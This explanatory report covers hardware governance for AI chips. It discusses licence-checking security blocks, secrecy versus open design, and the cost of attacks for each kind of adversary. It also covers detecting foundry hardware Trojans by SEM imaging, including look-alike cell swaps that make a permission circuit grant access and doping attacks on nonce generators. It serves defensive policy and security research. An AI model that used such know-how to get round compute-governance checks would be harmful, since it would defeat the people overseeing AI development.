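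Later in 2008, a group at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed how to recover a secret key in less than a second on an ordinary computer, after one or two exchanges with a genuine card reader. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop the group from publishing, and the court refused. Operators couldn't fix the cards with an update, because the cipher was built into the chip's hardware. They had to issue new cards, and often install new readers.

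Extracting the Mifare Classic's cipher would have done little harm if the cipher had been strong. AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic, has always been public. Secrecy hurt the Mifare Classic mainly by keeping outside experts from reviewing the design before millions of people carried the card. Still, the secret seems to have lasted 13 years, far longer than anyone should expect of a 28 nm governance circuit today. That may only mean that few people had tried to extract it, or that someone succeeded earlier and said nothing.

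### What secrecy can still do

Chip designers have mostly not followed Kerckhoffs's principle. Bellemare (2024) complains in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that the industry commonly adds unnecessary elements to its designs just to confuse attackers.

One reason for the habit, according to Petrie and Aarne, is that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. Adding one bit to the key of a good cipher doubles the work of guessing the key. Nobody knows how to make a physical barrier twice as hard to cross for so little money, so a designer who has only physical barriers may reasonably take whatever delay is available.

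The best-protected commercial devices follow this approach. The US government certifies cryptographic hardware at four levels, and in early 2025 only four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating. Petrie and Aarne note that neither company publishes much about how its devices detect tampering, and that nobody has publicly broken the current ones, although researchers did break an older IBM device. This is only weak evidence that secrecy helps, because the defences might be good enough to survive publication, or someone may have broken them without disclosing it.

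Secrecy also deters small chip owners more than large ones. A specialist firm charges $250,000 to $860,000 to analyse one circuit, so a company with 50 chips would usually do better to pay for its licences. For an owner with 10,000 chips, the same analysis costs $25 to $86 per chip, which is very little if the result is useful. Small owners are no longer deterred once anyone who has paid for an analysis sells or publishes it.

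Secrecy can be one layer on top of a design that would be safe without it. It might delay an attacker by a few months, and if it fails, the other protections remain. The main drawback is that fewer people can review the design. Bellemare quotes SIMPLE-Crypto, an association that develops open cryptographic hardware, as saying that a closed design limits what attackers understand, but also what everyone else can understand and improve. A designer can partly make up for this by paying outside experts to review the design in confidence. That is probably much better than no review, but the designer chooses the experts, and the public has to trust their conclusions.

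### How much use a delay covers

If each chip lasts five years, a year's delay covers much less than a fifth of the chips' total use, because the manufacturer keeps selling them after analysts have started work.

Suppose the manufacturer sells the same number of chips every month for *S* years, each chip works for *L* years, and an analyst who buys one on the first day needs *T* years to understand the circuit. If *T* is no longer than *S*, the share of all use that takes place before the analyst finishes is

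*T*<sup>2</sup> / (2*SL*)

The share is 5% if the chip is sold for two years, each unit lasts five years and the analysis takes one year. It falls to about 0.3% if the analysis takes three months. Doubling the delay quadruples the share, so a long delay may be worth paying for even though a short one is worth almost nothing.

Five years is a reasonable estimate of a leading chip's useful life. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an older generation stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one launches. If generations are two years apart, a chip bought at launch is useful for 4.7 to 5.9 years. A country that can't buy newer chips might use its mature-node chips for longer, and the delay would then cover an even smaller share of their useful life.

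An adversary can also start reverse engineering the circuit as soon as the first chip reaches a customer, which may be long before the circuit is needed. An off-switch might accept valid licences for three years before a crisis leads the authority to refuse one, and an adversary who plans ahead would use those years to work out how it functions.

The delay from a secret design is more useful if analysts can't get samples early, for example because the manufacturer keeps the chips in its own data centres, or if the secret only has to last a short time. A state that needs six months to find some smuggled chips could benefit a good deal from a circuit that takes nine months to understand. But if a circuit has to work throughout the life of a widely sold 28 nm chip, secrecy protects it for too little of that time to be the main defence.

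### The security block after disclosure

Petrie's main design meets Kerckhoffs's second requirement well. An analyst who has read an entire block knows the public key, the curve, the signature scheme and every gate that checks a licence. None of this helps the analyst forge a licence, because the private key was never on the chip.

Fresh nonces also remain secure after the design is disclosed, as long as they are unpredictable. A repeated nonce would let an old licence work again, and the Mifare Classic shows that a chip's nonces can be predictable enough to repeat. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness, so that an attacker who can influence one still can't predict the result.

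The block does less well on Kerckhoffs's third requirement, which includes being able to change the key. The public key is part of the layout, so the authority can't replace the matching private key for chips already in use. If a thief gets the private key, every chip with the matching public key will accept forged licences for as long as it is in use. A rewritable key would avoid this, but attackers could try to change it too. Petrie would keep the hardwired key and limit the damage by splitting signing power among several parties and giving different batches of chips different keys. The same problem arises if someone breaks the signature scheme, perhaps with a quantum computer, so Petrie also wants some blocks that use other methods.

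One of these uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits in antifuses, and the authority keeps a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 bits at random and requests their values. After 100 licences, up to half the bits are no longer secret, so an attacker would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in a request. Petrie estimates that guessing them would take around a year with a one-second delay per attempt. The estimate is probably too high, because some requests will happen to include mostly known bits. Publishing this design would do no harm, but the bits must stay secret, and IOActive's work on a 40 nm chip suggests that a good laboratory could read them from the antifuses.

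| Protection | If the design is public | On a 28 nm chip |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check with a hardwired public key | Still works | Still works |
| Fresh nonces | Still work if they are unpredictable | Still work |
| Secret bits or keys in antifuses | Still work | A good laboratory can probably read them, one chip at a time |
| Features too small to alter | Still works | Mostly lost |
| Thousands of separate blocks | Weaker, since the attacker knows where they all are | Weaker, since fewer fit |
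| Security logic right beside essential logic | Weaker, since the attacker knows which is which | Weaker, since larger features are easier to alter separately |

The cryptographic protections don't depend on the design being secret or on the process node. The physical protections are somewhat weaker if the design is public, and also if the chip is made on a mature node. An attacker who reads the circuit from the chip gets the same information as one who downloads the design, so the losses in the middle column would eventually happen even if the design were kept secret.

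### What the block loses at 28 nm

An attacker who can read the main design still can't forge licences. Their remaining options are to find a flaw in the logic, disturb the circuit while it runs, or physically change it. Physical changes are easier at 28 nm than below about 7 nm, where Petrie expects features to be too fine for common editing tools.

The number of blocks then matters more, because every alteration might damage the chip. Suppose an attacker has to alter every block, and each alteration has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something essential. About 37% of chips would survive if they had 1,000 blocks, but only about 1 in 22,000 would survive if they had 10,000.

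But on a mature node, 10,000 blocks would take about 11% of the transistors on a 3 cm² die at 28 nm, compared with 0.5% in an H100. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers would tolerate a similar mechanism if it raised costs by 1–2% normally, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if there were high-level support. If cost rises in proportion to the number of transistors, a 2% limit allows around 1,800 blocks on the 3 cm² die.

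The real number may be lower. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block is tight once designers add circuits that detect disturbances and logic that hides the chip's power consumption. Nobody has laid out a hardened version, but if these additions doubled the size of the block, only about 900 blocks would fit within the same limit.

A secure enclosure could make up for some of this. It surrounds the chip with sensors and disables the chip if someone breaks in, and it works equally well for any process node. But it also adds cost, which is harder to justify for a cheap, low-power chip than for an expensive accelerator.

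### Three kinds of adversary

How much these losses matter depends on who is attacking. Ansari divides adversaries into three tiers and argues that governance hardware needs a different standard for each:

| Adversary | Realistic attacks | What stops or limits them | What a secret design adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding fees or reporting rules | Changed firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Signed firmware, a secure start-up process, correct logic | A real obstacle, until someone sells or publishes an analysis |
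| Well-funded non-state groups | Measuring or disturbing selected chips | Hardened circuits and enclosures that make each chip costly to attack | A delay of months |
| States | Full reverse engineering, altering single chips, compromising the designer or factory | Inspections and registries that reveal the attack afterwards | Very little |

The last column is inferred from the costs and reading times for 28 nm chips. Ansari argues that tamper resistance doesn't have to be perfect. For companies and non-state groups, getting around the circuit only has to cost more than complying. For states, the aim is to ensure that an attack leaves evidence, much as nuclear inspectors aim to detect the diversion of material rather than make it physically impossible. This lower standard for states is also the realistic one, since O'Gara and colleagues list resistance to state-level tampering as an open research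 problem.

Ansari thinks that even states could not afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time. This is plausible for physical changes but not for flaws in the logic. If a state's laboratory finds a flaw that anyone can use without opening the chip, the finding takes almost no effort to copy, and the state might give it to a company in the first tier.

Physical attacks can also look affordable with a large enough budget. Petrie designed the block mainly against a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. An analysis that costs less than a million dollars would take under 0.1% of that budget, so keeping the design secret would barely matter. The project could spend up to $100,000 on each chip, or $10 per block if the chips are H100s with 10,000 blocks each.

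A project needs far more 28 nm chips than H100s to get the same computing power, so the same budget leaves less for each chip. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip, could do 92 trillion operations per second. An H100 can do 1,980 trillion, according to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). Matching the peak speed of 10,000 H100s would therefore take about 215,000 of the older chips, and a budget of $100,000 per H100 would come to around $4,650 per older chip. If each older chip had only 1,000 blocks, that would be less than $5 per block. This is much better for the defender than the $100 per block that the project could spend if it still had $100,000 per chip.

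The low performance of mature-node chips helps protect them from someone who wants a lot of computing power, but not from someone who needs only a few chips, for example to run one small language model without permission.

### The case for publishing

The flexHEG proposals contain the most developed argument for an open design. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put an AI chip inside a secure enclosure with a small extra processor. This processor would monitor the chip, and could prove to outsiders that the owner had followed certain rules or stop work that broke them. Unlike Petrie's blocks, it would be a separate component with updatable rules. Petrie and colleagues want its design to be fully open.

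Their first reason is trust. A government won't want a foreign-designed device in its data centres if the device might spy on it or shut them down. Publishing the design lets every party look for hidden functions and compare the design with scans of randomly chosen chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also says that inspectors may need to evaluate chip designs, so some disclosure is probably unavoidable in an international agreement.

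Petrie's block raises a similar worry. Thousands of blocks regularly send out random numbers (nonces), and a good random number looks exactly like encrypted data, so the owner of an isolated data centre might fear that the chip is leaking information in them. The owner can't rule this out by watching the output, but examining the design can at least show whether the block has access to anything worth leaking.

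The second reason is better security. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that commercial chip makers rush to release products and that buyers are poorly placed to judge their security. They think a slower, open process with expert review could produce much more secure chips. They suggest building on open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which design the small circuits that check a chip's firmware at startup.

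Openness is easier to arrange for a separate processor than for blocks spread across the chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that deep integration makes outside audits difficult. An auditor of Petrie's design would need to see much of the manufacturer's own layout to confirm that every important path through the accelerator passes through several blocks. Publishing only the block's design would not show whether it can stop the chip, because that depends on the surrounding layout. Baker and colleagues add that, for open security circuits in general, someone still has to check that the circuit is really connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

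### Objections to publishing

Manufacturers will object that publication gives away trade secrets. Baker and colleagues reply that manufacturers need to disclose only the relevant parts, and that greater confidence in the product's security would partly compensate them. They also reply that much of this information has reportedly been stolen already, but this argument is weaker because a design stolen by one rival is still worth hiding from the others. If the manufacturer showed the design only to inspectors, and the inspectors represented several states, all of those states would have it. Those states are the third-tier adversaries, so confidential disclosure would hide the design mainly from companies and non-state groups.

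A public design can also hide a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. DES is a mixed example, because its key was too short but its unexplained design choices later turned out to strengthen it against one important kind of attack. Outsiders were not told the reasons for every choice in either standard. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the designers to justify each choice to partners who don't trust them.

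If that isn't enough, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They give 5% to 10% as an example of the possible rise in overhead. The blocs wouldn't have to trust each other's processors, but they would both have to trust the enclosure that holds them.

The enclosure is the hardest part to publish safely. Mathematical proofs can show that a logic circuit follows its specification, but Aarne and Petrie point out that no comparable method exists for physical defences. Anyone who read the published design would learn where the sensors are and what they detect, and might find a way around them that reviewers had missed. Even Petrie and colleagues, who want an open design, suggest that obscuring the part of the system that collects information from the AI chip might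 help.

Aarne and Petrie sketch an arrangement that could make some secrecy acceptable. Each bloc would design the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so the designer would want them to be hard to open. The bloc that owns the chips would keep the designer away from them after installation, which would make a hidden backdoor difficult to use. The owner might still refuse a device that it doesn't fully understand.

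A mistake in a chip's permanent start-up code can't be corrected after sale, as Baker and colleagues note with the example of Apple's phones, and the same is true of a mistake in a hardwired licence check. If the designer first publishes a circuit after selling a million chips, attackers can use any flaw at once, while the designer can fix it only in the next generation. Publication is much more useful before the foundry makes the masks, when the designer can still fix any flaw that reviewers find before chips are made.

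## Checking foundry output with the same methods

Publishing a design before the masks are made lets reviewers check the files, but the foundry could still build something slightly different. It might disconnect a licence circuit from the logic it controls, or add a function the buyer doesn't know about. Security researchers call a malicious change like this a hardware Trojan. Inspectors can look for one by taking finished chips apart, much as an attacker would.

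An inspector who has the design files has a much easier job than a reverse engineer without them, who has to work out every cell and connection from the images. The inspector knows what should be at each position and only has to check whether the image matches. Many mistakes are also less serious. A smudge can give the reverse engineer a wrong netlist, but it usually gives the inspector a false alarm, which a person can dismiss by looking at the image.

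Inspectors can also compare a suspicious chip with a "golden chip" that they know is clean, which is how *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes visual inspection. But Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues point out in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that inspectors can't count on having a clean chip when the suspect is the foundry that makes them all. Imaging a second chip also takes time, which the trade magazine *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* (2026) gives as a reason to use the design layout as the reference when looking for ordinary defects.

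### From design file to suspicious cells

Puschner and colleagues compared chips with their design files in these steps:

1. They turned the die over and removed the silicon from the back, by milling and then etching, until the undersides of the standard cells were visible.
2. They photographed this layer with an SEM and stitched the images together.
3. They took the outline and type of every cell from the design file and fitted the outlines to the picture. Stitching errors had made the picture slightly trapezoidal, so they had to correct its perspective as well as rotate and scale it.
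4. Their software cut out a small image of each cell.
5. Where the design had only a filler cell, the software looked for vias, which show up as bright dots. Logic cells contain them and filler cells don't, so vias in a filler position suggest that someone has added a gate.
6. Where the design had a logic cell, the software compared its image with one of another cell of the same type. If the two differed too much, it flagged the cell as a possible replacement.

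A person then looks at the flagged cells. The whole check needs images of only one layer, and nobody has to know what the circuit does.

Imaging a single layer doesn't check the wiring, though. A foundry could cut the wire between an allowance counter and the logic it controls while leaving every cell in place. To rule this out, an inspector would also have to expose the metal layers and compare them with the design, using something like the exit-counting method that Harris and colleagues developed. That requires most of the laboratory work that single-layer imaging avoids.

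### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

The four chips in the study, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm, came from team member Thorben Moos's doctoral research, so the team had both the chips and their design files. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Moos changed the files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The others then searched for differences between the chips and the altered files without knowing where they were.

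Each file had ten changes at random positions. Four imitated added logic by putting a filler cell in the file where the chip had a gate. The other six replaced one logic cell with another of the same size. In total, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed, or about one in 85,000.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
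| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |

The team found every change on the three older chips and 37 of the 40 changes overall. Imaging took roughly one to two days per chip, and the comparison took a few hours. The team published its code, emsec's *ChipSuite*, with about 300 gigabytes of data, and the code runs on a modern laptop. Someone still has to align the images and tune the settings for each chip, and the team advises against spending more than a day on fine-tuning.

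At 28 nm, the team missed three of the six replaced cells. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The images were noisier than those of the older chips, and a speck of dust or a hair could cover a whole row of cells. Ruhr University Bochum suggests a clean room, a microscope designed for imaging chips, and better software. Co-author Steffen Becker told COMPAMED, a medical technology trade fair, that a better microscope would cost millions of dollars.

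At 30 seconds each, a person could check the 360 false alarms from the one-square-millimetre chip at 28 nm in three hours. A die of 3 square centimetres covered with similar logic would produce about 112,000, which would take one person 23 working weeks. An AI chip would probably produce fewer, because much of its area is memory.

### Cells that look alike

The 28 nm result did not establish whether the images were too poor or the cells looked too similar. A better microscope can reduce noise but can't distinguish identical patterns.

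*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, a March 2026 reanalysis by a team that includes some of the same researchers, used the same images to separate these explanations. For each type of cell, the researchers aligned 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed most of the noise. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that matched. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

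| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced cells found by the new method | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 30 | Over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

So the cells at 28 nm are more alike even after averaging out the noise. But the study covers only one cell library per node, so the results might be better or worse for another 28 nm library.

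Most of the look-alikes have opposite functions, which is why the researchers call them "invisible inversions". Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm are an inverter, which flips its input, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate and an XNOR gate, which always give opposite outputs for the same inputs. The identical pair at 40 nm is a cell that supplies a constant 1 and one that supplies a constant 0.

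The researchers also used the averaged patterns to look for the 2023 changes again. Their software flags a cell if it matches another type better than the type in the design file. It found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the earlier software had missed, so better software was enough to find those three in the existing images. The researchers developed the method on these same images, so it might do less well on a new chip. It also did badly at 65 nm, where it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias. (The paper's text says that false alarms fell on three of the four chips, but its results show a small rise at 40 nm, from 11 to 16.)

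Moos changed cells at random, but an attacker would choose replacements that look like the originals. The new method is no better than the old one at telling the identical pairs apart.

To show what such an attacker could do, the researchers laid out Ibex, a small open-source processor, at 65 nm and 28 nm and altered the circuit that controls whether a program may use protected functions. Three swaps at 65 nm, or two at 28 nm, made the circuit always allow access, without moving any wires. The researchers simulated the processor but never manufactured the altered version, and relied on the existing images to show how its cells would look.

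This Trojan is hard to see but easy to trigger. Anyone who runs a program that lacks permission to use a protected function will notice that the program can use it anyway. A version that waited for a secret signal would need many more swaps. A licence circuit altered in a similar way might accept every licence, and inspectors would notice only if they also tested invalid ones.

Designers can make these swaps detectable by leaving out cells that look identical. The researchers laid out the 28 nm processor again without the nine types of cell in the five identical pairs. This increased the area by 0.013% and power by 0.022%, and had a similarly small effect on timing. The foundry could still put the excluded cells into the chip, but a swap would be visible because the design would no longer contain any cells that look just like them. Finding the cells to avoid requires examining each cell library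 only once.

### Changes to the doping

A foundry can also change a circuit without changing any of its visible shapes, by altering the doping of a few transistors. In the best-known example, from 2013, Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni and colleagues showed how such changes could hold some of the flip-flops in a random number generator at fixed values, so that its output looked random but was much easier to guess.

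This kind of Trojan seriously threatens a licence circuit that relies on fresh nonces. If only 32 of a nonce's 128 bits were unpredictable, it would have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for old nonces to repeat.

The altered generator could even pass its built-in self-test. Such a test condenses the circuit's responses into a short checksum, and a faulty circuit occasionally produces the right checksum by chance. An attacker who knows the test in advance can look for fixed values that produce the right checksum. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* proposes making the test depend on a key that the buyer loads after manufacturing, or having a remote system send different test patterns each time. The foundry then can't know which checksum it has to match. It could still alter the test circuit, a weakness that the paper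 notes in other detection circuits built into a chip.

More sensitive imaging can also help. Some SEM techniques make differences in doping visible, but *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* says good images of a whole die would probably be expensive and difficult to get. Inspectors could also use a microscope that scans with helium ions instead of electrons. According to *He-ion beam imaging for accurate hardware trojan detection*, filler cells and heavily doped regions can look the same in an SEM, but helium-ion images and a reference layout are enough to detect both added and deleted cells. Inspectors could check the rest of the die with an ordinary SEM first, then use these slower methods only on the governance circuit.

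### Tests on a working chip

Electrical tests are cheap and leave the chip intact, but they are poor at finding Trojans. Knechtel and colleagues explain that factory tests look for manufacturing defects, so they aren't written to exercise functions that aren't in the design. If one particular 64-bit value triggers a Trojan, a tester checking a billion values a second would need 585 years to try them all.

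Inspectors can also look for extra logic by measuring a chip's power use or other signals. Chips of the same design vary slightly, and this variation can hide a small Trojan. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) uses a diamond-based sensor to map the magnetic field above a working chip, and a neural network to look for unusual patterns. The researchers tested this method on FPGAs, which let them add and remove Trojans quickly, so the results are weaker evidence about custom chips.

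Designers can try to leave a foundry no room to add extra logic. Knechtel and colleagues tested this in a contest on 7 nm layouts, in which 23 designers in four teams tried to protect the layouts and three attackers tried to insert Trojans. The designers spent about three times as many hours as the attackers, but even their best layouts could be exploited in places. The contest used only design files, and a mature-node layout might be easier or harder to protect.

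*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* recommends starting with cheap measures. Designers should protect the files on their way to the foundry and avoid look-alike cells, and inspectors should run electrical tests routinely. SEM inspection costs much more but can find a Trojan without triggering it. The paper recommends doping-sensitive imaging only for chips that justify the extra cost.

### How many chips to destroy

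SEM inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample and have to draw conclusions about the rest. Steffen Becker told COMPAMED that the method can find Trojans but can't supply chips that are guaranteed to be free of them.

If a share *p* of the chips contains a change, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 10% of the chips are altered, each sample has a 90% chance of being clean. The chance that 29 samples are all clean is 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or 4.7%, so inspecting 29 samples gives a just over 95% chance of finding an altered chip. The table gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance in other cases. The last column assumes that dust or noise hides the change half the time.

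| Altered chips | Samples needed, perfect inspection | Samples needed, half of altered chips overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Inspecting more samples helps only if the inspection can sometimes detect the change. If the foundry has swapped two cells that look identical, inspectors could destroy every chip without finding the swap.

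Destroying 299 chips at $1,000 each costs about $300,000, and the microscope time could be a bigger problem. A 91-beam microscope running at its advertised speed takes 18 hours to image one layer of a 3 cm² die. Imaging one layer takes about three weeks for 29 chips and more than seven months for 299. Steffen Becker thinks this kind of inspection is worth the expense only when there is already a concrete suspicion.

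A change in the mask is much easier to catch because it normally appears in every chip. One good sample is enough, and a few more protect against dust or damage. But a mask can hold several copies of a die, and the foundry could alter only one. At most two copies of a 3 cm² die fit on a standard mask, so at least half the chips would contain the change, and five samples would probably find it. A small security chip could have dozens of copies on one mask, so inspectors would want a sample from each position.

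To alter a smaller share of large chips, the foundry needs a separate mask for at least one layer and has to keep the altered wafers separate from the rest. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* warns that a foundry might accept this expense for a valuable enough Trojan, such as one that interferes with military operations.

Whether sampling is practical depends on how many altered chips the attacker needs. If a foundry hid 10,000 altered chips among a million, enough for the secret project that Petrie has in mind, inspectors would need 299 samples, only 0.03% of the total. But if the foundry hid ten spying chips in a shipment of 10,000, inspectors would have to destroy about 2,600, or a quarter of the shipment.

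These figures assume that inspectors choose samples at random from all the chips. A foundry that picked the samples itself would hand over clean ones. A state that controlled the foundry could also send the altered chips straight to its own data centre, so inspectors would have to take samples there as well as at the foundry.

### Hiding the circuit while letting states check it

Some measures that help inspectors also help attackers, just as camouflage hinders both. For example, if a designer avoids look-alike cells, an analyst without the design files can also identify the cells more reliably.

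Inspectors may not need the whole design, however. *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, provides layouts that contain only the outlines of the cells and an anonymous label for each cell type. The labels show which cells should look the same without revealing what they do, which is enough to run the comparison. A manufacturer could give several states a file like this and let each choose its own samples. The states could compare cryptographic hashes, or short fingerprints, of their files to check that they all had the same version.

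The anonymous labels would not keep the circuit secret from a determined state, which would have the chips and a laboratory and could go on to recover the netlist in a few months. The states might agree to examine the chips in a shared laboratory and take away only the results, but any state that could buy the same chips elsewhere could still study them in its own laboratory.

A matching file also shows only that the foundry followed the design, which might contain a backdoor. A state that doesn't trust the designer would want the full layout, including the wiring and the function of every cell. Karadağ and colleagues name unresolved legal limits on sharing data as one of the main barriers to public research on reverse engineering. An international inspection could face similar limits if the cell library belongs to the foundry or another supplier.

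In Petrie's main design, the security blocks are safe to show to every state. The surrounding accelerator layout is harder to share because it may contain trade secrets unrelated to licensing. The alternative blocks with secret bits could also allow inspection if every chip has different bits, because inspectors would learn only the secrets of the chips they destroyed.
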